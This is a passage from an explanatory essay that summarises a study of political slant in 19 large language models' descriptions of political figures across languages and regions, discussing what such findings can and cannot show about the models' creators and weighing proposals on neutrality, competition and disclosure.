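A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast amount of text how to produce text. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, which many people now use to look things up. Their developers choose the training texts and then adjust the trained models, for instance by having people rate the answers. These choices may influence what users learn about politics, whether or not the developers intend it.

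*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compares 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. It uses "ideology" in the descriptive sense, to mean a set of beliefs about the proper order of society. The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced many of them.

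Earlier researchers often gave language models questionnaires, but the answers vary with small changes in wording, and few users ask a chatbot to fill one in. Buyl and colleagues instead asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to judge what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They repeated this in each of the six official United Nations languages that the model supported. They also labelled the figures by political cause to see which causes each model's descriptions tended to favour.

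The models' descriptions varied with the language of the question. In English, French and Spanish, they were relatively favourable to supporters of human rights, equality and the European Union, and in Russian they were more critical of the West. The gaps were widest between American models in English and Chinese models in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

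Buyl and colleagues also found differences between regions, which they take as a sign that both the companies' choices and the texts available in each language matter. But the models do not all support the same languages, so the regional averages may partly reflect language. Comparing models from the same country in the same language avoids this problem. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In Chinese, Alibaba's model favoured people linked with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's leaned towards central planning.

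Buyl and colleagues measured the models' descriptions and sorted the models by where they came from. Despite their paper's title, they did not measure what anyone at these companies believes. They say they did not try to identify causes, because most companies had not published enough about how they built their models. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled xAI's, and Meta's resembled Google's, so companies with different owners can produce similar results. A critic could not work out what the owners think from the descriptions alone.

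The German project OpenGPT-X explicitly designed its model Teuken to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Teuken's descriptions in French and Spanish were far out at the progressive end of the range. This is what one would expect if the design had worked, but one model is not enough to show that the design was the reason.

The intention behind Teuken is also public, and a reader who shares those values may welcome it. The study doesn't show that the project gains power or money if readers come to agree with the model. For the other models, the company's interest is mostly a guess. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu aims its model at the Chinese market, while Alibaba may want to do well on international rankings. If so, each company is giving its own customers what they want, which is more like what Kogelmann's newspapers do than what the quarry owner's does.

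Chinese leaders are among the people Chinese models describe most favourably, so it is easier here to say who might benefit. But the slant might come from a deliberate choice by the company or from the texts it used for training. Buyl and colleagues also did not test whether reading the descriptions makes anyone think better of those leaders, whereas the economists who studied the textbooks could ask students what they believed.

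A critic would also need to say what is wrong with a particular description. Buyl and colleagues refuse to call any of the models biased, because they think there is no neutral position from which to measure bias. This invites Horkheimer's complaint about Mannheim: if every model has an ideology, calling one ideological does not count against it. A critic can still check the facts in a description, and the researchers compared the descriptions with Wikipedia summaries to confirm that the models had identified the right person. Such a comparison would catch a false date or a false charge, but it would not show whether a description is fair when it gives a politician's schools one sentence and his prisons none.

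Buyl and colleagues therefore advise governments not to force neutrality on the companies, because whoever defines "neutral" could abuse that power. They prefer many competing models and rules against a monopoly. That would deal with the valley's problem of a single newspaper if people used more than one model, but they may not. The Beijing students didn't read foreign news until someone pointed them to it. Buyl and colleagues also suggest that their findings may lead governments to support home-grown models that reflect local views. A government that did so could end up deciding which local views to include, much as China's education ministry did with its textbooks.

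They also propose that companies should have to disclose the design choices that affect a model's political slant. Disclosure would give a critic some of the evidence she gets from the owner's letters, and might show whether a slant was deliberate. To learn whether the slant also served the company, she would have to find out what the model's users came to believe and what the company gained as a result.
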